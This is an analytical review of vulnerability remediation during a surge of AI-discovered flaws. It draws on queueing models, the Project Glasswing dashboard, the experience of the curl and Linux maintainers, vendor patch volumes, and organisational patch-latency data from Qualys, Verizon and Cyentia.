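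Two studies from an overlapping group of researchers tested queueing models against repair records. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) tried to estimate how many people an organisation has and how much they can do, using only the times at which its tickets opened and closed. They used records of more than 4,000 flaws found between 2017 and 2024 by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service for open-source software, and security tickets and alerts from a global logistics company from 2019 to early 2025. Many of the company's tickets had little to do with software flaws. For example, one spike came from employees who needed recovery keys for their encrypted disks.

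Etcibasi and colleagues used the opening and closing times to reconstruct the number of open items in each period and the share of time the queue spent at each length. They used these shares to divide the history into stretches in which the queue behaved consistently, ten for OSS-Fuzz and three for the company. For each stretch, they simulated queues with many combinations of worker count, m, and total capacity, b. They kept the pair whose simulated queue closely matched the real one in the share of time spent at each length.

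The simulated queues matched the real ones closely, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) of about 0.11 for OSS-Fuzz and 0.05 for the company. For OSS-Fuzz, a simulation that drew directly on the raw records did no better. Matching the real queues was a fairly easy test, however, because the researchers chose separate settings for each stretch of history and then compared the results with that same history. There are also no staffing records to check the OSS-Fuzz estimates of 221 to 250 workers against, and those estimates are based on the assumption that the developers of hundreds of separate projects are one team in which anybody can fix anything.

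The company did have such records, which makes its results more informative.

| Period | Staff, recorded | Staff, estimated | Jobs a day, recorded | Jobs a day, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2019 | 119.7 | 129 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 106.0 | 107 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| April 2020 to early 2025 | 103.5 | 107 | 15.4 | 13.9 |

Etcibasi and colleagues conclude that their errors are typically 4–9%, and most of the table agrees. The staff estimates are good for a method that doesn't use a staff list, although the 2019 estimate is 8% off the record and the text says all of them are within 5%. The largest error is in the middle period, a short one in which the company's workload was changing. The estimate of 32.9 jobs a day for that period is 39% too high. A single error proves little, but workloads also change rapidly during a surge, which is when people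 would most want to use the method.

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the OSS-Fuzz records in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, which also models AI speeding up both attack and defence. Their version of the data has 4,410 flaws in 260 projects. Exponential distributions, which M/M/1 assumes, were a poor fit for both the gaps between reports and the repair times. For repair times in the first 64 weeks, the mismatch was 1.34 with an exponential distribution and 0.42 with the best alternative. Reports and repairs were both far more uneven than M/M/1 allows, so the times it gives for the ten-a-week team are probably optimistic for real projects.

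Yun and colleagues describe the repair times as heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long repairs are rare but much more common than under an exponential distribution. Suppose two projects each take three weeks on average to fix a flaw, one with exponential repair times and the other with heavy-tailed ones. After ten weeks the projects look similar, with 3.6% of flaws still open in the first and 3.2% in the second. After 100 weeks, the first has practically none left, while the second still has about one in a thousand open. A project with heavy-tailed repair times that receives thousands of reports will therefore build up a stock of very old flaws.

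Because of this stock, a surge affects the backlog for a long time. Yun and colleagues prove that the covariance between the backlog now and the backlog a time h later is λ times the integral, over s from h to infinity, of the share of flaws that take longer than s to fix. The two backlogs are correlated because some flaws are in both. With exponential repair times, the correlation fades quickly as h grows. If the share of flaws still open after time s falls roughly as s<sup>−α</sup>, with α between 1 and 2, the correlation fades so slowly that a quiet year is a poor guide to the long-run average. Stucke's estimate of α for the Apache issues is 2.24, just outside that range, so the strict result may not hold there, although very old issues still dominate the average.

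The proof assumes an unlimited number of workers, so no flaw waits for a free developer. A backlog can therefore persist for years without any shortage of capacity if some repairs take very long. The recorded repair times run from report to fix, so they include any waiting. They don't show whether a flaw that stayed open for two years was hard to fix or sat behind other work. Adding staff would help much more in the second case.

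### Why finished work is a poor measure of capacity

Most of the calculations above need a value for μ, and organisations rarely know theirs. Faghani suggests estimating capacity from past closure rates, but this gives too low a figure for a team with time to spare, because such a team closes only as many tickets as it receives. The ten-a-week team closes 8 flaws a week in a normal year. Somebody who took that for its capacity would put its utilisation at 1 instead of 0.8. For the 12-week surge, they would predict a backlog of 144 instead of 120. They would also predict that the backlog never clears, because a capacity equal to the normal arrival rate leaves no spare time to work through it.

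The logistics company's results probably contain this mistake. Estimated capacity fell from about 33 jobs a day to 14, while estimated staff fell only from 129 to 107. The usual number of incidents also fell, from about 200 a week to about 100, so the simpler explanation is that people closed fewer tickets because fewer came in, not that each person became about half as productive. The check against company records can't show which explanation is right, because the recorded figures are also average throughput. Data from 2025 could have helped, because new detection software then pushed incidents up towards 500 a week. If the same staff had closed many more than 14 tickets a day, their capacity must have been higher all along. Etcibasi and colleagues left that period out of the analysis.

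Stucke's most alarming result has a similar weakness. About 94% of new Apache issues, and nearly all of those in Mozilla's tracker, joined queues with an estimated utilisation of 1 or more. Stucke calculated utilisation from the rate at which each project completed issues. This method gives a value close to 1 for any project that keeps up, however much spare time its developers have, and a value above 1 for a project that leaves some issues open that nobody means to fix. Stucke found many issues in both trackers that had been open and inactive for at least a year. Issues in the apparently overloaded queues took about three times as long to resolve, so some of those queues were probably under strain, but the 94% figure does not measure how many.

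Throughput shows capacity when there is always work waiting. NIST's 42,000 entries in 2025 are a fair measure of what its staff could process that year, because thousands of unprocessed entries were waiting throughout. A team can look in its own records for similar periods, when the backlog was large and the number of closed tickets stayed level even as more arrived. These periods need to be long, because what a team can do for a short time, as wolfSSL did with ten engineers on its inbox, may be well above what it can sustain. In some organisations the number of fixes also rises with the backlog, so no single value of μ describes them.

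Average repair times tend to be too low when they leave out flaws that are still being fixed. Anthropic's two-week average for serious flaws has this bias, and so do the repair times from Etcibasi and colleagues, who removed every company ticket that people were still working on because it had no closing time. Suppose a team has recently received 100 reports. It has fixed 50, taking two weeks each on average, and the other 50 have been open for five weeks so far. The average for the finished tickets is two weeks, but the average for all 100 will be more than three and a half weeks by the time the last one closes.

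The effect is probably small in the logistics company's records, because they cover six years and a typical ticket closed in about a week. It is much larger during a surge, when a large share of reports are recent and the slowest repairs have not had time to finish. The average for finished tickets can then stay flat, or even fall, while the real delay grows. A better calculation includes open tickets and treats the time each has already waited as the minimum it will take.

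## How fast maintainers and vendors produce fixes

The most detailed public record of how fast people fix AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. About 50 partners use Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic searches more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. On 22 May it opened a dashboard for the open-source findings. Anthropic had sent reports to 281 projects by then and, by its own count, to 680 by 2 November.

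| | By 22 May | By 2 November | Increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates (suspected flaws, before anyone checks them) | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reports sent after outside review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 12.8 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21.3 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. The number of reports without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

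These rates mislead, mostly by making repair look slower than it is. Reports from October were still well inside the usual 90-day window on 2 November. Some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic has to search for those fixes with Claude and expects to miss some. Nearly two thirds of the reports went out without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some of these will be false alarms that need no fix. By contrast, the November totals understate the maintainers' workload because they leave out reports that Anthropic had recognised as duplicates of its own, so maintainers had to deal with more than 21 a day.

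The 90-day window can't explain most of the gap, though. By 2 November, maintainers had known about every flaw on the May list for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 known fixes were for the 1,596 reports on that list, which is very unlikely, about 61% of those reports would still lack a fix. Duplicates, false alarms and unannounced fixes would lower that share, but they would have to be extremely common to bring it near zero.

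Most reports also can't be getting resolved within the two weeks that Anthropic gave as the average for serious flaws. At 21 reports a day and 14 days per report, Little's law gives about 300 open reports, but there were 4,458. Maintainers presumably let minor flaws wait, but by May they had fixed only 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical.

Anthropic also has a backlog of flaws to report. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, over three times as many as Anthropic had reported after review. Maintainers already knew about some of the rest, and others had not yet been reported because nobody had time. Fixing is even slower. Maintainers had replied to 71% of all reports and fixed 12%. More reviewers would therefore lead to more reports, but to more fixes only at projects whose maintainers have spare time.

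Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's reports average only 7.5 per project, which shouldn't overwhelm many teams, so the strain probably comes from the uneven spread of those reports and from all the reports that other people send.

### Doubts about the data

Some outside experts distrust the dashboard. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (June 2026) called it weird that almost none of the flaws had fixes, suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity examined the list of individual findings about three weeks after it went online. The list showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 with a CVE or a GitHub advisory. It also left out CVE-2026-4747, the only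 CVE Anthropic had named when it launched the project. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline with no published details, and in several cases the fix was older than the report.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Anthropic identifies a finding on the list only after its disclosure window closes, which can be 45 days after the fix, so the list would lag behind the number of advisories. CVE-2026-4747 was on the list by November. Fixes that came before the reports would be a bigger problem if Anthropic took credit for them, but it counts a flaw as patched only if the fix came after the report. For the thousands of findings still secret, the company publishes only a hash, a fingerprint computed from the details. Outsiders can use the hash later to check that nobody altered the finding, but it doesn't help them confirm now that the flaw is real.

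Garrity also calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its 23,019 candidates at its early pace. By November, nearly 33,000 candidates had not led to a report, and reporting them at 21 a day would take more than four years. Many will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, so the real queue is shorter, but Anthropic has clearly been finding candidates faster than it reports them.

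The low number of fixes is less strange than Schneier suggests. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, but that figure includes bugs already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The May sample contained only findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were valid and 62.4% were still rated high or critical after review. Maintainers then make their own judgement, which can be much harsher.

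### How curl spends its time

Stenberg's file-transfer tool, curl, has roughly thirty billion installations and an unusually open record of its security work. On 5 November 2026, the project received a single email listing 45 claimed security flaws from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches projects that sign up. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers accepted five as flaws, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining claim was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about.

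Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to the outside firms' figure, but the maintainers considered only 11% of the 45 to be flaws. More serious findings would probably be accepted as flaws more often, since Anthropic itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity and curl had recently raised its own threshold for calling something a flaw. Still, maintainers can agree with nearly every report in a batch and find few that need an urgent fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about the 45.

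Reports to curl have improved greatly since late 2025. Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025 mentions twelve reports in one week, none of which the team could confirm. The project stopped paying for reports in February 2026, and by April Stenberg no longer considered false reports a problem (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). The team was confirming 15–16% of reports as security flaws, about the same share as in 2024. About another 43% of reports so far in 2026 have described ordinary bugs.

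The number of reports rose at the same time. Before the surge, according to Stenberg, the seven-person security team received three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour. By late May 2026, the team was receiving more than one report a day on average, about double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026).

Better reports also take longer to handle. In the October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said the work takes "hours to days per issue", though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Maintainers may be able to reject an invented report as soon as they look for the function it names, but with an accurate report they have to work out whether the problem could ever hurt a user. Many reports now describe strange combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use, and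 nearly all of them are very long.

The surge has therefore raised curl's utilisation, because reports arrived faster and the team handled them more slowly. If an average report takes one working day to assess, seven reports a week are more than one full-time person can handle. At the April rate, only one of those seven is a flaw. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all day on reports and worrying about the health of the team.

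Finding these flaws costs very little compared with reviewing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan. That figure excludes the cost of fixing anything, and curl's reports take far longer than half an hour each.

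Disputes over how serious a flaw is can continue long after it is fixed. In December 2025 the curl team fixed a mistake in how curl matches website names to certificates, and decided that the bug was too unlikely to matter to deserve a CVE. The reporter disagreed and appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and other posts, Stenberg describes answering the same question from MITRE in February, May and June. MITRE sided with curl on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

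For each confirmed flaw, the team also has to find out which version introduced the mistake, write an advisory and discuss both with the reporter. Once the team publishes a set of fixes, researchers feed them to AI models to look for gaps in the repairs and similar mistakes elsewhere, so each release brings in more reports. By November the team had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, compared with only 188 published in the project's entire history up to early May.

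Fixes then have to wait for a release. On 15 September Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. Users got the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report, in a version that also fixed 21 less serious flaws (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). The team had already shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six for this flaw, and didn't want to cause new problems by rushing further. Assessment is the slowest step for most reports to curl, but this flaw was so obviously serious that the release took longer.

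### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has around 40 million lines of code and many more developers than curl. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each. The number rose to about 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2. New versions come out roughly every nine or ten weeks, so version 7.2's total works out to more than 20 fixes a day. That is about seven times the rate of known fixes for Anthropic's findings across 680 projects.

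Writing fixes is probably not the kernel's tightest limit, since the number of fixes has tripled along with the load. Sorting the reports seems to be harder. Maintainers say they received two or three a week two years ago and five to ten a day in 2026, an increase of more than tenfold. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private mailing list for security reports "almost entirely unmanageable".

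Reports have grown faster than CVEs, but this doesn't mean that kernel maintainers are leaving most flaws unfixed. Developers fix many flaws in public that nobody reported to the private list, and different people often report the same flaw. Most of the CVEs are also low priority or affect obsolete code. The maintainers have eliminated some of this work by deleting such code. Earlier in 2026 they removed dozens of CVEs' worth of it, including a batch of old drivers and all support for ISDN, an old type of digital phone line.

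### Firms that fix their own code

Several software makers have shipped fixes much faster than the projects on Anthropic's dashboard. Mozilla released 271 fixes in Firefox 150 in April, while the maintainers of 680 open-source projects took until November to reach 629 fixes.

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday. It fixed 137 flaws in July 2025, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11's massive July 2026 update* (2026). In June 2026 it fixed nearly 200, then a record, as Krebs on Security reported in *A Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026). In July 2026 it fixed about three times as many as in June. By then the year's total was already higher than that of any full year in the past two decades, according to Paganini's *Patch Tuesday security updates for July 2026, the largest update ever* (2026).

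Counts of the flaws Microsoft fixed in July 2026 differ. Krebs on Security (2026) reported at least 570, while other outlets reported 621 or 622. Microsoft's release notes, *July 2026 Security Updates* (2026), list 622, including 416 in Windows and 46 in the Edge browser. They separately list another 428 in Chromium, the Google code that Edge runs on. Without Edge's 46, the total would be 576, so the lower count probably leaves out the browser.

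Chrome versions 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 major versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google itself found 371 of the 429 flaws fixed in version 149, according to a PCWorld report that longform.social reposted. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put Chrome's total for the year at over 1,800 fixes by the end of July.

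Later versions had fewer fixes. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) listed 370 for Chrome 151, and its September notice of the same name listed 230 for Chrome 153. Google may be starting to run out of flaws its tools can find. But it was also moving to a new version every two weeks, so each version would cover fewer days of work and contain fewer fixes.

### Why the firms were faster

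Companies used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day on the dashboard. Anthropic says a large part of the reason is that the companies were searching their own code, so they didn't have to persuade someone outside the company that a flaw mattered. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic didn't say how serious those flaws were and each company chose what to fix. But coordinated disclosure does add work on both sides that a company can skip when it searches its own code.

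Firms can also throw out weak findings before a developer sees them. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes a system in which several AI models debate each suspected flaw in Windows. A second system tries to prove the remaining findings, and only the most certain reach the engineers. Google's system for Chrome removes duplicate reports, reproduces each bug, rates its severity and sends it to the right developer. This used to take people between five minutes and half an hour or more per report, and Google estimates that automation saves hundreds of hours a month. The maintainers of curl do most of the filtering themselves.

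A firm also has some control over how fast flaw reports arrive. If Microsoft's engineers fall behind, the company can postpone its next scan, although other people will keep sending reports. Volunteer maintainers can't postpone the scans that strangers run on their code.

Firms can also pay more people and order them to put security first. Microsoft and Google both have AI draft fixes for developers to review, and both already had large automatic testing systems. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) describes the company's programme for handling flaws as one of the largest in the industry. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, took in about $2.4 million in 2024. curl belongs to no company or foundation, and its developers depend on support contracts.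 When it stopped taking reports for all of July, no new customers signed up for a contract that would have kept help available.

The firms' record is hard to judge, however, because Microsoft and Google announce their own findings only after fixing them. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes the number of reports that still lack a fix. Outsiders can see that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a month, but not how many remained unfixed. The firms are certainly fixing more flaws than before, but they may not be fixing a larger share of the ones they know about.

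How quickly vendors fix individual flaws is uncertain. Google says triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days for Chrome. But the release notes for Chrome 151, which came out in July, list a critical flaw that Google itself had reported on 18 May, at least six weeks earlier. One flaw can't establish an average, but the one-to-two-day figure evidently doesn't apply to all flaws, or even to all critical ones.

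Microsoft's release schedule alone can account for much of the delay in its fixes. If engineers finish fixes evenly through the month, each waits about two weeks on average for the next Patch Tuesday. Microsoft can release urgent fixes early, and in May it told customers to expect this more often. It keeps the monthly schedule for most other fixes to software that customers run themselves, because a predictable date helps them plan. Some of the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 must have waited similarly, since Mozilla can hardly have finished them all on the same day.

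Google has shortened the wait for Chrome fixes by releasing security updates weekly, and it is testing two releases a week. It now points to a delay on the user's side. Chrome downloads updates automatically but applies them only when the user restarts the browser, which many people put off.

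## How fast organisations install fixes

Patch latency is the time between a fix becoming available and somebody installing it on a given machine. Studies rarely measure exactly that, because most of their data come from scanners, programs that check an organisation's machines for known flaws. Some studies count from when a scanner first detects the flaw, and others from when CISA adds it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used.

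### Why averages mislead

Average patch times, like maintainers' average repair times, usually leave out flaws that are still open. Suppose a company has 100 machines with the same flaw. It patches 60 of them after 10 days and 30 after 70 days, and never patches the last 10. The average for the patched machines is 30 days. When another flaw appears a year later, the company again patches 60 machines after 10 days, but only 10 after 70 days, and leaves 30 unpatched. The average falls to under 19 days, although three times as many machines remain unpatched.

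A survival curve avoids this by showing the share of flaws still open at each age. In the example, both curves fall to 40% on day 10, but on day 70 the first drops to 10% and the second only to 30%. The half-life is the age at which half the flaws have closed, which equals the median if the median also counts flaws that are still open.

Studies also follow recently found flaws for less time than older ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 flaws close within a month of being found. Of the 60 still open, scanners found 30 only a month before the study ended, so it has no data on their second month. Of the other 30, 15 close in the second month. Leaving out the 30 recent flaws would put the share open after two months at 15 in 70, or 21%, while counting them all as open would put it at 45%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, takes the share of observed flaws that stayed open in each month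 and multiplies these shares together, which gives 60% × 50% = 30%. It assumes that the recent flaws will close at the same rate as the others.

Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives a half-life of 159 days and a mean repair time of 183 days for more than 500 firms. If flaws closed at a constant rate, the mean would be 1.44 times the half-life, or 229 days, and a long tail of slow repairs would push it higher. The published mean is probably too low because it leaves out flaws nobody had fixed.

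### What the scans found

The best-known early figures come from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analysed customer records from Kenna Security, which sold software for managing flaws. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) found that 12 firms took 90 days to close half their flaws and still had 18% open after a year. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3* (2019) covered nearly 300 firms and over two billion flaws, counting a flaw once for each machine it affected. These firms closed a quarter of their flaws in 26 days, half in 100 and three quarters in 392. If they had closed half of the remaining flaws every 100 days, they would have reached three quarters in 200, so the flaws still open after the first few months closed much more slowly than the rest.

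Recent studies focus on flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The sample included more than 13,000 organisations, and the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-found flaws.

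Qualys, which sells scanning and automated patching, supplied data for Verizon's report and published a longer analysis of its own, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). The analysis follows about a billion instances of KEV flaws at more than 10,000 organisations, counting one flaw on one machine as one instance. Each year in the table runs from November to October.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
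|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Open 7 days after detection | 62.1% | 63.5% | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| Open 7 days after KEV listing | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Open 28 days after KEV listing | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Open 364 days after KEV listing | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Average days from detection to repair, closed instances only | 79.5 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 23.6 |

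In the last year, the average repair time fell by a quarter, while the share of flaws still open four weeks after listing rose by eight percentage points. This is the same pattern as in the 100-machine example, on a larger scale. HackerOne's *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* reports it too, in data from the company's flaw-reporting service. The average time to fix critical findings improved by about 73%, while the share that organisations resolved fell from over 83% to under 40%.

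Qualys also gives a median of nine days from detection to repair, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has removed it everywhere. A company that patches 990 of its 1,000 laptops by day nine and the last one on day 43 would fit both figures.

The table only partly supports Qualys's conclusion that volume overwhelmed defenders in 2024–25. The year before, the number of instances grew faster (by 145%, against 78% in 2024–25), yet the share still open after four weeks fell. The size of the deterioration also depends on when counting starts. The share still open a week after KEV listing rose by eight points, but the share still open a week after detection rose by only two. CISA may have been listing flaws sooner after their fixes came out, which would have left organisations less time to patch before listing. Verizon's figures suggest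 that complete repair got slower, but they draw on Qualys's data, so they are not independent confirmation.

### Machines that stay unpatched

In the latest group, about 47 million instances, or 9%, were still open a year after listing. That share had fallen by only 0.7 percentage points in the previous 12 weeks, and Qualys takes this to mean that organisations had practically stopped working on the remaining instances.

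The tail may look flatter than it is because Qualys includes in the one-year figure some flaws that had been on CISA's list for less than a year when the data ended. In the 2023–24 group, 15.1 million instances were open at the one-year mark and 10.7 million when observation ended, so organisations closed about 29% of them later. In the latest group, the count fell only from 47.3 million to 47.1 million, as expected if Qualys had little time to observe late repairs. The share that nobody will ever patch is therefore probably well below 9%.

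Machines that are patched late can account for most of an organisation's exposure, even if there are few of them. Follina was a flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines when the flaw became public in 2022. About 170 were still unpatched after 23 days, 65 after three months and 15 after a year. About 70% of the total days that machines spent unpatched after disclosure came after day 23, when more than half of the machines had already been patched.

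### Does repair keep pace with the backlog?

The Cyentia Institute also compared the number of flaws each firm closed in an average month with the number it had open. Firms of all sizes closed about one in ten. On a logarithmic scale, the number of open flaws accounted for 93% of the variation in the number closed (R² = 0.93).

If a single firm kept closing the same share during a surge, its backlog would settle where closures equal arrivals:

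backlog = arrivals per month / share closed per month

If 1,000 flaws arrive each month and a firm closes 10% of its open flaws monthly, its backlog settles at 10,000. A firm that closed 15% would settle at about 6,700. If arrivals double, the first firm's backlog eventually doubles, but its average wait stays at ten months because it also closes twice as many flaws. A team with fixed capacity can't close more flaws when arrivals rise. In the table, both kinds of team start with 10,000 open flaws, and arrivals double to 2,000 a month.

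| Months after arrivals double | Open, if the team closes 10% a month | Open, if the team closes at most 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 14,700 | 16,000 |
| 12 | 17,200 | 22,000 |
| 36 | 19,800 | 46,000 |

A flaw that joins the back of the fixed team's queue after three years would wait nearly four years. But the two backlogs differ by less than 10% after six months, so a firm could easily mistake one situation for the other early in a surge.

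The 2019 finding is weak evidence about surges because it compares different firms. A firm with ten times as many open flaws usually has about ten times as many machines, and more staff to look after them. By Little's law, a firm that closes a tenth of its backlog each month leaves flaws open for about ten months on average. The finding therefore means that large and small firms are about equally slow, though this is only roughly true. For flaws with no known exploit, large firms took 117 days to close half and small ones took 70. The top performers, whom Cyentia had selected partly for speed, closed just under a quarter of their open flaws each month.

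Qualys's records are more useful here because they follow a growing load. Organisations had closed 79 million instances by four weeks after listing in 2022–23, 216 million in 2023–24 and 343 million in 2024–25. A fixed limit on closures would have kept the number level. Between the last two years, closures rose by 59% while the load rose by 78%, which is much closer to proportional repair than to fixed capacity. However, some of the growth comes from organisations and machines new to the data, and the new organisations have their own staff to install fixes.

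Organisations close a nearly constant share of flaws in the first week after detection. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, relays Verizon's suggestion that this share may be a "speed of light", an upper limit, for repair that depends on human approval. It may well be a limit on how quickly organisations patch, but it can't be a limit on how many flaws they patch, since they closed roughly the same share of a load that had grown nearly eightfold.

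Verizon's figures look more like the result of fixed capacity. The median organisation had 11 KEV flaws in one year and 16 in the next, while the share fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Multiplying these gives about four fully fixed flaws in each year. This is rough because it combines a median with a share for the whole sample, but it suggests why the two data sets differ. An automatic update can reach most machines however many flaws it fixes, but to fix the last few machines, staff have to find them, work out who owns them and arrange a time to restart them, and they can do only so much of that.

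The evidence therefore favours proportional repair for machines that update easily and fixed capacity for the others. More money may do little to change this. In a follow-up that combined a survey with repair data, Kenna Security's *Study finds companies using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) slower* (2019) reports that firms with adequate security budgets patched faster but did not have higher capacity.

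### One update, many fixes

Installation can keep pace with a surge mainly because fixes come in batches. An organisation tests and installs an update once, however many fixes it contains. The Cyentia Institute noted in its second volume that patches fixing several bugs at once also leave defenders with fewer decisions to make.

The work of installing fixes depends on the number of products, how often each one updates and how long testing takes. A company with 40 products that each update once a month and need three hours of testing per update would spend 120 hours a month on testing. If ten of those products switched to weekly updates, the total would rise to about 220 hours, even if nobody found any more flaws. Vendors that release more often to shorten the wait for fixes can therefore overload customers who test every release. A surge in discovered flaws also adds work when it affects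 products that used to need few updates, or when larger updates cause more failures.

How vendors deliver updates seems to strongly affect how fast organisations install them. In Cyentia's 2019 data, firms took 37 days to fix half their flaws in Microsoft products and 549 days for Oracle's. Cyentia took the gap as strong evidence for scheduled releases and automatic distribution. Some of the gap must come from the kind of software, since a database that runs a company's orders often can't restart overnight the way an office laptop can. Cyentia also notes that fixes to Oracle's Java are notorious for breaking other programs.

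Qualys found a similar divide among 52 KEV flaws with well-documented attacks. The median repair time was consistently under 14 days for laptops and other user devices, but it was 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software and 232 days for one in Cisco's network equipment. These were prominent flaws, so the numbers may not apply to ordinary ones.

### Where batching fails

Having to shut systems down to patch them delays fixes but doesn't necessarily limit how many an organisation can install. A factory that stops its machinery twice a year can install 50 fixes in one stop about as easily as five, but each fix waits three months on average. The problem comes when a flaw is too dangerous to leave until the next scheduled stop, and the factory has to make an extra one.

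A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer others. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws, while some low-risk ones can wait until a system's next major upgrade. In Qualys's latest data, which cover organisations of all kinds, 68% of KEV instances were still open a week after listing.

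On embedded devices, one fix to a library such as wolfSSL may require a separate update for every model that contains it, the reverse of batching. Many of these devices also have no automatic way to receive a fix. Doug Britton of RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded devices, calls patching them "difficult or impossible" in Federal News Network's *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason*. That is too strong as a general rule, since OpenWrt shipped the wolfSSL fix.

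Equipment that its maker no longer supports gets no updates, so the owner has to replace or disconnect it. In February 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to find and replace unsupported firewalls, routers and similar equipment at the edge of their networks. The agencies have 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). Testing updates faster doesn't speed up replacement much, because the organisation still has to buy and configure new equipment.

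A fix can also be missing from the version that people install. Open-source developers usually repair a flaw first in the main branch, the copy of the code where they prepare the next version. They then have to backport the repair, which means copying it into each released version they still support. If they forget, they leave a backport gap, where the released software still has the flaw although the repair is already public.

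Roi Nisimi of Orca Security has been scanning open-source projects for missing security backports, which are fixes that were never copied to older versions still in support. He reports thousands, though some may be false alarms or affect versions that nobody supports any more. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi explains that maintainers mostly knew they were fixing a security flaw, and that the change often named the official advisory. Backporting is largely manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small projects often neglect to automate it, or set up a label for changes that need backporting and then don't use it.

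An organisation can install every release on the day it comes out and still run software with one of these flaws. If it has the skill, it can write the missing fix into its own copy. Otherwise it has to wait for the maintainers, who may not know the fix is missing and may already have a queue of new reports.

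## Choosing which flaws to fix first

Attackers use very few published flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws for which VulnCheck first had evidence of attacks in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those months. If defenders could identify the flaws attackers use and fix them first, they could leave most of the surge for later.

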